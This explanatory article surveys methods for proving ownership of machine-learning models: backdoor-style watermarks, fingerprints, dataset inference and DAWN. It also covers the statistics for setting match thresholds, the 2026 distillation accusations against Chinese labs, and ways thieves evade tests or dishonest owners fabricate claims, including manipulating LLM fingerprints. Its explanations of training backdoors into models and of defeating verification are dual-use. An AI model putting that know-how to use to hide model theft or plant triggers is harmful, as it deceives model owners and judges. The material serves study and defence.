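# Choosing a method to prove ownership of a machine-learning model: accuracy loss, privacy, evasion and cost

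## What ownership verification is and what it can cost

Ownership verification means testing a machine-learning model to find out whether its maker derived it from someone else's model or data. The owner makes the claim, the suspect is the party whose model is tested, and a judge decides between them. The judge could be a court, a platform that hosts models, or an expert whom both sides accept. Most of the controlled experiments on such tests used small image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. The disputes now in the news concern large language models, and so far the accusers have mostly relied on a different kind of evidence.

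### The distillation accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and labs commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper models from their own large ones. Anthropic objected because the accounts broke its terms of service and because it does not sell access to Claude in China.

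In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. That month, Anthropic raised its figure for Alibaba to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to the news site 93.5 The Lloyd.

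Anthropic attributed the February campaigns by matching internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced request metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. It also saw nearly half of MiniMax's traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This evidence is about accounts and traffic, and Anthropic's post does not describe testing any DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax model.

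The agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), is similar in its treatment of DeepSeek and Moonshot. It lists the American models each company queried and the abilities each sought, and it describes how they got access, including through resellers known as "transfer stations". The dates for DeepSeek are puzzling, because the advisory places the distillation for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the source models, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025.

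The companies have said little in reply. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*), and none of the six companies immediately responded to the September advisory (Bloomberg, *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*, 2026). Two days after the advisory, Stan knew of no company rebuttal (*China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). China's commerce ministry did respond, calling the claims groundless and distillation a common practice (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

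US officials said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. The closest thing to a factual rebuttal came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee quoted in July in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Xian said that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, which would have left Moonshot two weeks to train a frontier model. His argument is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 is dated 9 June and a developer can add another model's answers late in training.

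Traffic records can be good evidence that somebody at a company collected answers. They don't show whether those answers were used to train a particular model, and outsiders have to take the records largely on trust because the accuser holds them. The researchers in Shen's article complained about this lack of published evidence. Testing the suspect model can help show whether the answers were used, and a judge can repeat the test if the owner designs it well. The test cannot identify who opened the accounts, so an owner with a serious case would want both the records and the test.

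### Copied weights, extracted models and borrowed data

The simplest violation is copying a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model to the hosting site Hugging Face, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by an employee of an early-access customer. Later that year the team behind a model called Llama3-V withdrew it after critics showed that it was derived without attribution from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Anyone could download that model's weights, so the violation was breaking its licence. Comparing the files is enough to identify an exact copy, but a thief will usually have trained the copy further or trimmed it, so the evidence has to survive such changes.

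The 2026 accusations are of model extraction, in which the suspect sends inputs to the owner's model, collects the answers and trains a new model on them. For language models, this is usually called distillation. The new model has its own weights and may have a different internal design, so comparing weights cannot show that extraction took place. The evidence has to come from behaviour that passes from one model to the other through ordinary answers.

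Unauthorised use of data is different again, because the suspect may never have touched the owner's model, and the owner may not even have one. A photographer or hospital that suspects a company of training on their files needs evidence that the company used those files, and similarity between two models is irrelevant.

A *stolen model* is one produced by any of the three wrongs, and an *independent model* is one built for the same task without the owner's model or data. "Stolen" is a technical label here and does not imply a legal finding. Several experts in Shen's article denied that distillation is theft of intellectual property, arguing that a model's output has no copyright.

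The tests a judge can run also depend on access. White-box access means being able to inspect the weights, as anyone can when a company publishes them. Black-box access means only being able to send inputs and read outputs, as with a paid online service. Black-box outputs vary in detail. One image classifier may return "cat, 93%; dog, 5%" and another only "cat", which provides much less information for a test. An owner who suspects a closed commercial service will normally start with black-box access and may need a court order to get more.

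### What the four methods change

To watermark a model, the owner changes it to include a secret behaviour or signal, for instance by training an image classifier to give chosen wrong answers to a few odd pictures. Those pictures and their chosen answers form the trigger set. A suspect model that gives the same wrong answers is unlikely to have learned them independently.

In the radioactive data method, the owner slightly alters the training examples before anyone trains on them, so that a model which learns from them carries a statistical trace. The method is named after the radioactive markers that doctors use to follow a substance through the body.

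Fingerprinting does not alter the model. The owner looks in the finished model for a trait that copies should share and independent models should lack, such as the particular mistakes the model makes on difficult inputs.

Dataset inference is a kind of fingerprinting and also leaves the model unchanged. Models tend to treat the examples they were trained on slightly differently from other examples, so dataset inference tests whether the suspect model treats the owner's private training examples that way. Unlike other fingerprinting methods, it uses private data, which the owner may have to expose to prove ownership.

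An owner must put a watermark or radioactive data in place before the theft, but can use a fingerprint or dataset inference after becoming suspicious, provided the original model or the private data still exists.

Terms for these methods vary between papers. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for the whole field of identifying models. They call watermarks "invasive" fingerprints, and those that leave the model unchanged "intrinsic" fingerprints. They distinguish both from text watermarking, which puts a statistical signal into the text a model writes so that someone can later trace it. A text watermark may also help to identify a model trained on that text, though that isn't its purpose.

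Any of these tests can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an independent model that the test labels stolen, and a false negative is a stolen model that it labels independent. The choice of threshold depends on how many false positives a judge can tolerate. A false claim is a false positive that a dishonest owner produces on purpose. Research has so far concentrated on dishonest suspects, according to the security researcher N. Asokan, whose slides *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy* cover several of these methods.

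### Adversarial examples and private training

Model owners usually worry about more than theft. They may also need to protect their models against manipulated inputs and keep training records confidential, and these defences can interfere with an ownership test.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a few small stickers that a driver would hardly notice might lead a classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer creates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model the correct answer for each. Robust accuracy is the share of adversarial examples that a model classifies correctly. A model might classify 90% of unaltered signs correctly but only 55% of altered ones, in which case its robust accuracy is 55%.

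Adversarial examples can also support false ownership claims. Some of them fool many models at once, even unrelated ones. Asokan points out that a dishonest owner can present these as a trigger set, and an independent model will then give the "secret" wrong answers.

The literature uses "evasion" both for fooling a model with an adversarial example and for a thief's attempt to make an ownership test fail, and Asokan's slides contain both uses. Here, *verification evasion* means only the second, in which the thief changes a stolen model, or wraps it in something such as a filter that blocks suspicious queries, so that the test no longer recognises it.

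Membership inference is working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its cancer patients, and the model is typically 80% confident about people who were not in its training data. An outsider who enters a neighbour's details and gets an answer with 99% confidence has some reason to think the neighbour was a patient there, though the inference is uncertain for one person. Dataset inference helps a model's owner show ownership using much the same difference in how the model responds to records it was trained on, and adds up weak signals over many records.

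Differentially private training limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. The usual algorithm is DP-SGD. At each step of training it works out the change to the weights that each record calls for, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. If the limit is 1 and one unusual patient's record calls for a change of size 8, the algorithm cuts that change to 1, and the noise then helps to hide what remains. The formal guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. For a training procedure M and any set S of possible results,

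Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

where ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. Take ε = 0.1 and ignore δ. If some result has a 10% chance when the patient's record is in the data, its chance without the record must lie between about 9% and 11%, so the result tells an observer almost nothing about the patient. At ε = 3 the two chances may differ by a factor of 20, and the guarantee is much weaker.

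Differentially private training can make ownership harder to prove because it limits what a model memorises. Many watermarks need the model to memorise a few strange examples, and dataset inference needs it to retain information about its training data.

### How to measure the four costs

Accuracy loss is the difference in accuracy between a protected model and an unprotected one that the same developer trained in the same way, measured on test examples not used to train either model. If the unprotected classifier scores 92% and the watermarked one 90%, the loss is two percentage points. Accuracy varies slightly by chance between training runs, so a gap of a few tenths of a point between single runs is little evidence of a real loss. For language models, the comparison uses scores on standard sets of tasks, and Xu and colleagues call preserving this performance "harmlessness". A fingerprint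 causes no accuracy loss because it doesn't change the model. If the owner also uses adversarial training, robust accuracy belongs in the comparison too, because a watermark could weaken that defence without reducing ordinary accuracy.

Ownership verification can disclose training data in two ways, which need separate measures. First, the procedure may require the owner to show private records to the judge or send them to the suspect's service. This disclosure is measured by how many records each party receives. Second, the protection may make the model easier to attack. Researchers test for this by running membership inference against the model with and without the protection, on equal numbers of training records and other records, so that guessing would be right half the time.

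Ease of evasion can be measured by the share of stolen models that escape verification after the thief tries to evade it. The thief can train the model further, prune it (delete weights that contribute little) or add noise to it. Xu and colleagues add merging it with another model, and changing the inputs or the way the model picks its words without altering the model itself. The share of escapes means little unless we also know how much work evasion takes and how much accuracy the model loses. A watermark that disappears after an hour of further training gives poor protection, but one that disappears only when the model has lost a fifth of its accuracy may be good enough, because the stolen model is then worth little. Extraction should be tested separately because, according to Asokan, a watermark that the owner embeds by training the model on wrongly labelled examples does not survive it.

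Finally, verification takes compute, for any extra training and for preparing the test, and queries, which are the inputs the judge must send to the suspect model. Besides adding expense, queries can reveal the test, because a suspect who notices thousands of peculiar inputs from one customer can block them or answer them differently. Protecting against false claims adds further expense. Asokan warns that the judge becomes a bottleneck if it generates the trigger sets and fingerprints itself, and that checking whether each owner generated them honestly is expensive.

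## Setting the standard of proof before accusing anyone

An ownership test produces a number, such as 34 matches on 100 trigger inputs, and the judge should decide what number counts as proof before anyone runs the test. The judge also needs some assurance that the owner prepared the triggers honestly. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a general procedure that fits most published methods and shows that a dishonest owner could abuse it.

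### Committing to a claim in advance

The owner trains a model, prepares a trigger set, and computes a cryptographic commitment to the model, the trigger set and the owner's name. A commitment is a short string that the owner can publish without revealing its contents. If the owner later changes even one label in the trigger set, the string no longer matches. The owner posts the string somewhere that reliably records the date, such as a public bulletin board, and does nothing more unless a suspect appears.

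In a dispute, the owner gives the judge their model and the trigger set. The judge checks them against the owner's commitment, runs the triggers through both the owner's model and the suspect model, and compares each model's match rate (the share of triggers on which it gives the expected output) with a threshold. The owner wins if both models pass and the owner's commitment is older than any the suspect made. The judge needs only black-box access to the suspect model, and the suspect doesn't have to know about the test.

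The date of the commitment matters because anyone can invent a trigger set for a model that already exists. You could send a hundred odd pictures to a competitor's classifier, write down the answers and present the list as your watermark. A commitment made before the competitor's model existed rules this out. If the real owner committed first, the date also defeats the claim of a thief who adds a second watermark to a stolen model and says they own it.

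Dates can also settle disputes with more than two parties. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a company publishes a model, a customer trains it further and adds a watermark, and a third party copies the customer's version. The copy may carry both watermarks. The company shows that it came first by finding its own watermark in the customer's version too.

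A timestamp proves when the owner made the trigger set, but not how they made it or whether they built the model. A thief who commits to a stolen model before its owner does will therefore have the older date. In practice there may be no date at all. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamped commitment, and Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, acknowledge that the trusted registry their method needs does not exist yet. Innocent developers also have a reason to commit to their models, because under this procedure an older commitment defeats any claim prepared later.

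### How many matches could be luck

If the owner draws the trigger labels at random from m classes, an independent model matches each label with probability 1/m, even if the model is badly biased. With ten classes, a classifier that labels every strange picture "cat" will match about a tenth of the trigger labels, because about a tenth of them are "cat". If the owner had labelled every trigger "cat", the same classifier would match all of them, and the 1/m probability would not hold.

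With n triggers, the probability that an independent model gets k or more matches is

Pr[X ≥ k] = Σ C(n, j) · (1/m)^j · (1 − 1/m)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j triggers match. This is the binomial test. If k is the number of matches the suspect model actually got, the result is its p-value, the probability that an independent model would do at least as well by luck. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, use the same formula, written in terms of mismatches, for watermarks with 100 triggers.

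With 100 triggers and 10 classes, an independent model should get about 10 matches by chance. The probability of 20 or more matches is about 2 in 1,000, and the probability of 30 or more is about 2 in 100 million.

The formula predicts the false-positive rate accurately when the owner is honest. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) ran 36,000 trials on each of four datasets, testing models against unrelated trigger sets. At thresholds meant to keep false positives below 1%, the formula predicted rates of 0.29% to 0.94%, and the trials gave 0.28% to 0.97%. With 50 triggers, the number of matches needed to meet the 1% limit fell from 16 for six classes to 11 for ten and 7 for twenty-six.

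A p-value of 0.002 is the chance that an independent model would match at least this well by luck, not the chance that the suspect is innocent. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 independent models and one stolen one, and accuses everyone whose model gets 20 or more matches. About two independent models will pass by luck, so only about one accusation in three will be right. An owner has a much stronger case if traffic records already point to one company than if the match came from scanning a whole hosting site.

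The more models an owner tests, the higher the threshold has to be. The chance of at least one false positive among those 1,000 independent models is about 86%. The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the tolerated error by the number of tests. To keep the total risk below 1%, an owner with 100 triggers and ten classes needs 19 matches when testing one model, 26 when testing a thousand and 31 when testing a million. Testing a million models therefore requires only 12 more matches than testing one, provided the owner discloses how many were tested. The same correction applies when an owner tries several trigger sets on one suspect model and reports only the best result.

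Language models don't have a fixed list of classes, so an accuser has to measure the chance of a lucky match. Russinovich and colleagues ask ten secret questions and accept two expected answers as proof. Based on models without the watermark, they put the chance of a lucky match at 1 in 1,000 per question. That gives a false-positive rate of about 4.5 in 100,000. They choose the expected answers from a list of 256. If an independent model matched at 1 in 256 instead, the false-positive rate would be about 15 times higher.

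Instead of assuming a rate, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give random prompts to the suspect model, the owner's model and a set of unrelated "control" models, and count how often each pair picks the same next word or word fragment. The test counts the suspect as derived only if it agrees with the owner's model significantly more often than with any control. On benchmarks covering more than 600 models, 90–95% of the test's positive findings were correct, and it found 80–90% of the derived models. That is useful for deciding whom to investigate, but it is not enough for an accusation, because 5 to 10 of every 100 positive findings are wrong. The errors are not all sampling noise, since two medical models built independently on similar data may give similar answers. Nikolić and colleagues say that their 5% significance level cannot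 bound errors of this kind.

White-box access allows firmer statistics. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) gives exact p-values for whether two models started training from independent random weights, regardless of their training data. The exact p-values depend on assumptions about the models' design and training. The test also wouldn't catch a distilled model that started from its own random weights, which is the kind of copying at issue in the 2026 accusations.

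### Three ways to set the threshold

The binomial test only guards against chance matches. A judge also has to consider how many matches a stolen model would still produce after some modification. Liu and colleagues compare three ways to account for this.

The judge can train several independent models and use the highest match rate among them as the threshold. This threshold is low, which favours the owner because a thief will find it hard to get under, but an innocent model may exceed it by luck. The judge can instead make several extracted copies of a protected model and use their lowest match rate. This favours the suspect, because a thief who damages the watermark slightly more than it was damaged in the judge's copies will escape. As a compromise, the judge can average the match rates of both groups. Liu and colleagues call this the mixed threshold and consider it the most sensible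 in practice.

They measured all three thresholds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. For a watermark by Adi and colleagues, made of unrelated pictures with random wrong labels, the threshold was 10% from independent models, 48% from extracted models and 29% when mixed. A 10% threshold doesn't protect against false accusations, since by the binomial formula an independent model would reach it more than half the time. The mixed threshold is much stricter, because an independent model would get 29 or more matches out of 100 by luck about once in 10 million tests.

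Relying on the formula alone can be misleading. Lukas and colleagues' fingerprint uses adversarial examples as triggers, and independent models gave the owner's labels for up to 28% of these triggers, even when the owner was honest. The formula puts the probability of that at about 3 in 10 million. It fails here because the owner didn't draw the labels at random, and different models tend to make the same mistakes on adversarial examples. For such fingerprints, the threshold has to be based on tests of real models.

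The judge must set one threshold for everyone before any claim arrives. To do this, the judge has to act as an owner, training a protected model and making triggers for it, and then train the comparison models, which is expensive.

### How a dishonest owner gets innocent models to match

A timestamp does not stop a dishonest owner from using adversarial examples that transfer, which means they also fool unrelated models. The owner trains an ordinary model without a watermark, alters some pictures until the model gives wrong answers, and commits to those pictures and answers. When a competitor's later model makes many of the same mistakes, the false ownership claim succeeds because the commitment is genuine and predates that model.

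Drawing the labels at random does not prevent this, because the owner can draw a random label for each picture and then alter the picture until models tend to output that label. The chance of a match is then no longer 1/m.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes, 11 watermarks and 5 fingerprints (counting dataset inference), and concluded that all of them were vulnerable to this attack, which they tested on six. To make the triggers transfer better, they altered the pictures to fool several helper models at once. They used ten helper models for CIFAR-10, eight for a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a larger picture collection, and two for Amazon's face-analysis service Rekognition. Each trigger set had 100 pictures. The table shows the results for the hardest setting, in which the owner's and suspect's models had different designs and different training data. The first two numbers in each cell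 are the mixed and extracted thresholds, and the last is the innocent model's score.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi (watermark on unrelated pictures) | 29 / 48 → 94 | 24 / 32 → 73 | 42 / 59 → 68 |
| EWE (watermark tied to ordinary features) | 33 / 64 → 69 | 38 / 63 → 88 | 3 / 2 → 68 |
| Li (watermark in ordinary-looking pictures) | 62 / 100 → 94 | 65 / 100 → 73 | 56 / 56 → 68 |
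| DAWN (false answers to some customers) | 39 / 76 → 69 | 43 / 82 → 88 | 26 / 45 → 68 |
| Lukas (adversarial fingerprint) | 58 / 87 → 94 | 30 / 46 → 73 | 29 / 36 → 68 |
| Dataset inference | 81 / 73 → 100 | 70 / 63 → 100 | 14 / 8 → 100 |

Scores are percentages of triggers matched, except for dataset inference, where they measure how differently the model responds to the supposedly private data. The thresholds for dataset inference are in the opposite order because the method produces false positives even when everyone is honest.

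There were 42 combinations of scheme and suspect, including easier settings where the two models shared a design or training data. The false claim exceeded the mixed threshold in all 42 and the extracted threshold in 35. Liu and colleagues say only Li's watermark resisted the false claim at the extracted threshold. But their own figures show that the claim also failed against DAWN on CIFAR-10, where the innocent model matched 69% of the triggers, below the 76% threshold.

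The Rekognition result is the most striking, since Amazon's model was a commercial product about which the researchers knew almost nothing. It is also weaker than the others because the task had only two possible labels. Guessing would match about half the triggers, and 68 or more matches out of 100 would happen by luck about twice in 10,000 tests. A judge who also demanded a p-value below one in a million would have rejected that claim, but would have accepted the 94% match on CIFAR-10 and ruled against an innocent developer.

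The attack takes little compute. For CIFAR-10, training the ten helper models and making the triggers took a little over three hours on one graphics processor. A dishonest owner's model with only 75% accuracy was enough to beat every mixed threshold against a suspect model with 86%. The dishonest owner does need data similar to the suspect's, so a model built on rare private records, such as scans of an unusual disease, may be safer from false claims.

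### What the remedies cost

The judge could require a mathematical proof that the owner's software generated the triggers correctly. This achieves little for a watermark, because the owner can choose doctored pictures before running the software. For a fingerprint, the proof would have to cover the training of the whole model, and Liu and colleagues consider the computation this requires overwhelming.

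The judge could instead make the triggers. For watermarks, every new model would then need the judge, even if nobody ever disputed its ownership, which is the bottleneck Asokan warned of. Fingerprints are easier, because the judge can wait for a dispute and then compute the fingerprint from the model the owner committed to. This remedy doesn't work for dataset inference, where the owner can doctor the data beforehand, or for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries.

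As a more practical check, the judge can train some independent models, run the owner's triggers on them, and reject the claim if the test also labels those models stolen. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, in the slides for *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution*, consider this effective for every scheme, and the judge can reuse the models in later disputes. But the judge needs suitable training data, and has to make repeated claims costly so that a dishonest owner can't use them to study the judge's models. The check also depends on the timestamp. Without one, the owner can query the suspect's model directly and make triggers that fool only that model, so the test won't label the judge's models stolen.

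Suspects can try to protect themselves with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the innocent model's match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the mixed threshold of 29% for Adi's watermark. The model's ordinary accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%, and adversarial training typically takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. A dishonest owner can counter this by altering the pictures more heavily. It seems unfair to ask innocent developers to accept lower accuracy and longer training for partial protection, and the money is better spent on the judge's independent models.

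### False claims against newer methods

Later work has found the same weakness in other fingerprints. Shao and colleagues attacked three fingerprints that compare the outputs of two models on chosen inputs. They used pictures so easy that every model gets them right with high confidence, rather than pictures that models get wrong, and this makes unrelated models look alike. The evidence is uneven. For ModelDiff, the average distance between independent models on pictures of dogs fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 typical of stolen models. For Zest, it fell from 0.177 to 0.114 but stayed above the 0.095 of stolen models. SAC could hardly separate the two groups even before the attack.

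Their remedy is to make the owner register a specific target in advance, such as a 256-pixel black-and-white logo. The owner adjusts the test pictures until the protected model's outputs spell out the logo, and a suspect model must reproduce it with fewer than about 32% of the pixels wrong. No independent model passed in 144 tests. Shao and colleagues also tried and failed to make logos that transfer between models. They calculate that random test pictures would pass at most once in a billion tries, but this again rules out only passing by luck, and they have no proof that a cleverer dishonest owner would fail.

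False claims are possible against language models too. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack on HuRef, a fingerprint that combines a model's weights with input text. Carefully chosen text made Qwen1.5-7B look closely related to Llama2-7B, an unrelated model, without any change to either model. The paper proposes a fingerprint that depends only on the weights, which leaves the owner no input to manipulate but requires white-box access.

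Russinovich and colleagues try to stop the owner from choosing the expected answers. A hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable but repeatable number, picks each one from the list of 256. Its input includes all ten questions, so changing one question makes it pick every answer again. They calculate that matching all ten answers by guesswork is practically impossible, but their rule requires only two matches. A dishonest owner could write ten questions that nearly every model answers predictably, such as "Reply with the word Sure", and keep changing the wording until two of the expected answers happen to match the predictable ones. With a 1 in 256 chance per question, this should take about 1,500 attempts, which a computer can make in under a second. A judge could prevent this by requiring many more matches, or by asking a few unrelated models the same questions.

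There seems to be no published repeat of the Rekognition experiment on a current commercial model, so nobody knows how often a false claim would succeed against one.

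## Embedding a watermark in the model

The binomial test can show that a suspect model matches more triggers than chance would explain. A stolen model will do this only if the owner trained the original on those triggers before anyone copied it. Most watermarks use a backdoor, a technique taken from attackers, who train a model to behave normally except on inputs that carry a secret sign.

### Teaching a classifier 100 wrong answers

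The standard design comes from *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018). The owner collects 100 abstract pictures unrelated to the model's task, called triggers, and assigns each a random class. One of the original triggers got the label "automobile". The owner then trains the classifier as usual, but adds two triggers to every batch of 100 ordinary pictures. Over 60 passes through the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, training uses each ordinary picture 60 times and each trigger about 600 times.

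The owner commits to the trigger set before releasing the model, and a judge can later test a suspect model on the 100 pictures. The watermarked models gave the assigned labels for all 100. Unmarked models did so for 7% of the pictures on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and none on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. These rates are about what guessing would give.

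Using abstract pictures as triggers interferes little with the model's main task, because training it to label a swirl of colour "automobile" doesn't conflict with how it classifies real cars. Since the labels are random, a trigger that becomes public reveals nothing about the others.

Because the labels are random, the network also has no rule to learn and must memorise each picture separately. It can do this because modern networks have far more weights than their task requires. ResNet-18, the network in these experiments, has about 11 million weights, while 100 random labels drawn from ten classes contain only about 330 bits of information. A network with little spare capacity would lose some accuracy on its ordinary task. Adi and colleagues warn that accuracy will drop if the trigger set grows too large.

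An owner can also add the triggers to a finished model by training it a little further. This saves time, but a thief can then remove the watermark more easily.

### Why extraction can leave the triggers behind

A thief who copies the weights copies the watermark too. A thief who extracts the model by training a copy on its answers may not, because they send only ordinary inputs and the answers contain little or nothing about the triggers. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a tiny model that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if they add up to more than 1. Its owner adds a watermark by making the model also answer "yes" whenever the second number is −1, which no ordinary user would send. A copy trained on ordinary inputs learns to add the two numbers almost perfectly, but it answers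 "no" when the second number is −1 because its training data contained no negative numbers.

They found similar results in real classifiers. Extracted copies of models with an ordinary backdoor watermark gave the watermark's label on only 0.3% to 9% of the triggers, after subtracting the rate expected from an unmarked model.

Later results are more mixed. In *ComMark*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extracted models carrying the abstract-picture watermark in 24 settings, and the copies matched between 6% and 100% of the triggers. The highest rates came from an attack called Knockoff, in which the thief sends the model varied photographs that need not belong to its task. Some of these may resemble the triggers closely enough to transfer the watermark to the copy. An owner therefore can't count on a backdoor watermark either surviving extraction or disappearing.

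### DAWN: giving every customer a few wrong answers

Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, avoid the problem by having the thief train the watermark into the stolen copy. DAWN is a program that sits between an unwatermarked model and its customers and changes a small share of the model's answers.

For each query, DAWN combines the input with a secret key and computes a 256-bit hash. The first half of the hash determines whether the customer gets a wrong answer, and the second half determines which one. The same query always gets the same reply, so repeating it doesn't expose a wrong answer. The owner keeps a list of the wrong answers each customer received. If a customer trains a model on the replies, the model memorises the wrong answers too, and the owner can use that customer's list as the trigger set. Because every customer has a different list, a match also identifies the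 customer's account, which an ordinary watermark can't do.

The owner can calculate the number of triggers needed in advance. Szyller and colleagues assume that the service has a million customers, that the owner may have to try every customer's list of triggers, and that matching half of a list is enough. To keep the total chance of a false match below 1 in 2^64 (about 18 billion billion), the owner needs 109 triggers for a model with ten classes, 47 for one with 43 classes and 27 for one with 256. The share of wrong answers is the number of triggers divided by the number of queries a thief would need to extract the model. It is 0.43% (109/25,600) for a handwritten-digit classifier that takes 25,600 queries to extract, and 0.11% for a CIFAR-10 model that takes 100,000.

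In experiments at these rates, extracted copies of six models matched between 71% and 100% of their triggers. Five of the copies were about as accurate as copies made without DAWN, but the copy of the digit classifier was 79% accurate instead of 95%.

The accuracy loss affects every customer, because DAWN doesn't distinguish thieves from honest users. At the average loss of 0.11 percentage points, a hospital that sends 10,000 scans will get about 11 deliberately wrong readings, and sending the same scans again won't correct them. Szyller and colleagues note that the watermark is hardest to remove where data is scarce, and they give the example of medical imaging, where a deliberately wrong answer could do serious harm.

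The accuracy loss also depends on how many queries and accounts the owner expects a thief to use. If someone could extract the digit classifier with 2,560 queries instead of 25,600, the owner would have to answer 4.3% of all queries wrongly. A thief who spreads queries over several accounts causes a similar problem, because each account receives only some of the triggers. Szyller and colleagues calculate that they could still identify 35 colluding accounts on their 256-class model while keeping the loss below 1%. Against thousands of accounts, as in the February 2026 accusations, the owner would have to use traffic records to link the accounts and pool their triggers.

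### Entangled watermarks: sharing features with the main task

Jia and colleagues try to make the watermark inseparable from what the model learns for its ordinary task. In a small digit classifier with a backdoor watermark, they found that triggers and ordinary digits activated different neurons. The network had in effect split into two parts, and extraction copied only the part that classified ordinary digits.

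To prevent this split, the owner takes pictures of one class, such as the digit 1, stamps a small square on each, and labels them as another class, such as 9. During training, the owner also pushes the network to represent stamped 1s and real 9s in the same way. A measure called the soft nearest neighbour loss tracks how well the two groups mix:

S = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ]

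Here xᵢ is the output of one layer of the network for picture i, N is the number of pictures, and T sets how much close neighbours count. In the top sum, j runs over the other pictures in the same group as i, and in the bottom sum, k runs over all the other pictures. If the stamped 1s and the real 9s form separate clusters, nearly all of a picture's close neighbours belong to its own group, so the fraction is near 1 and S is near 0. If two groups of equal size mix completely, the fraction is about one half and S is about 0.69.

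On batches that contain triggers, the network minimises

ordinary loss − κ · (S added up over the layers),

so it gains by mixing the groups. The owner chooses κ (kappa). A higher value helps the watermark to survive extraction but reduces accuracy on the main task.

Extracted copies then matched 19% to 66% of the triggers, compared with at most 9% for the ordinary backdoor. Jia and colleagues calculate that an owner could claim even the copy with the fewest matches with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries. However, 95% confidence is a low standard for an accusation. Since all the triggers have the same label, the judge also has to measure how often unmarked models match them by chance.

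Everyone who uses the model, including its owner, bears the accuracy loss because the watermark is in the weights. The size of the loss depends very much on the type of network. ResNets contain shortcuts that pass a layer's input straight through, which makes a stamped 1 easy to distinguish from a real 9. Forcing these two groups together can make a ResNet confuse ordinary pictures as well. Jia and colleagues therefore took the ResNet triggers from an unrelated collection, but on pictures of clothing the ResNet still lost 3.3 points of accuracy compared with one that had an ordinary backdoor, while a simpler network lost 0.2.

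### Language models that memorise secret replies

For language models, the usual equivalent of a trigger set is a list of prompts with fixed replies, such as the ten secret questions in *Chain & Hash*. The owner trains the finished model a little further on these pairs and later checks whether a suspect service gives the same replies. This mainly helps companies that publish a model's weights under a licence and suspect someone of hosting the model in breach of it. If Jia and colleagues' argument is right, these methods should do little against distillation, because a distiller who never sends the secret prompts won't see the replies to them.

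*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a method that later papers still use for comparison. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) tested a version that uses eight random strings as prompts and another random string as the reply to all of them. A suspect model is flagged if it gives that reply even once. An unrelated model would almost never give it by chance, but a host can easily recognise and block such prompts.

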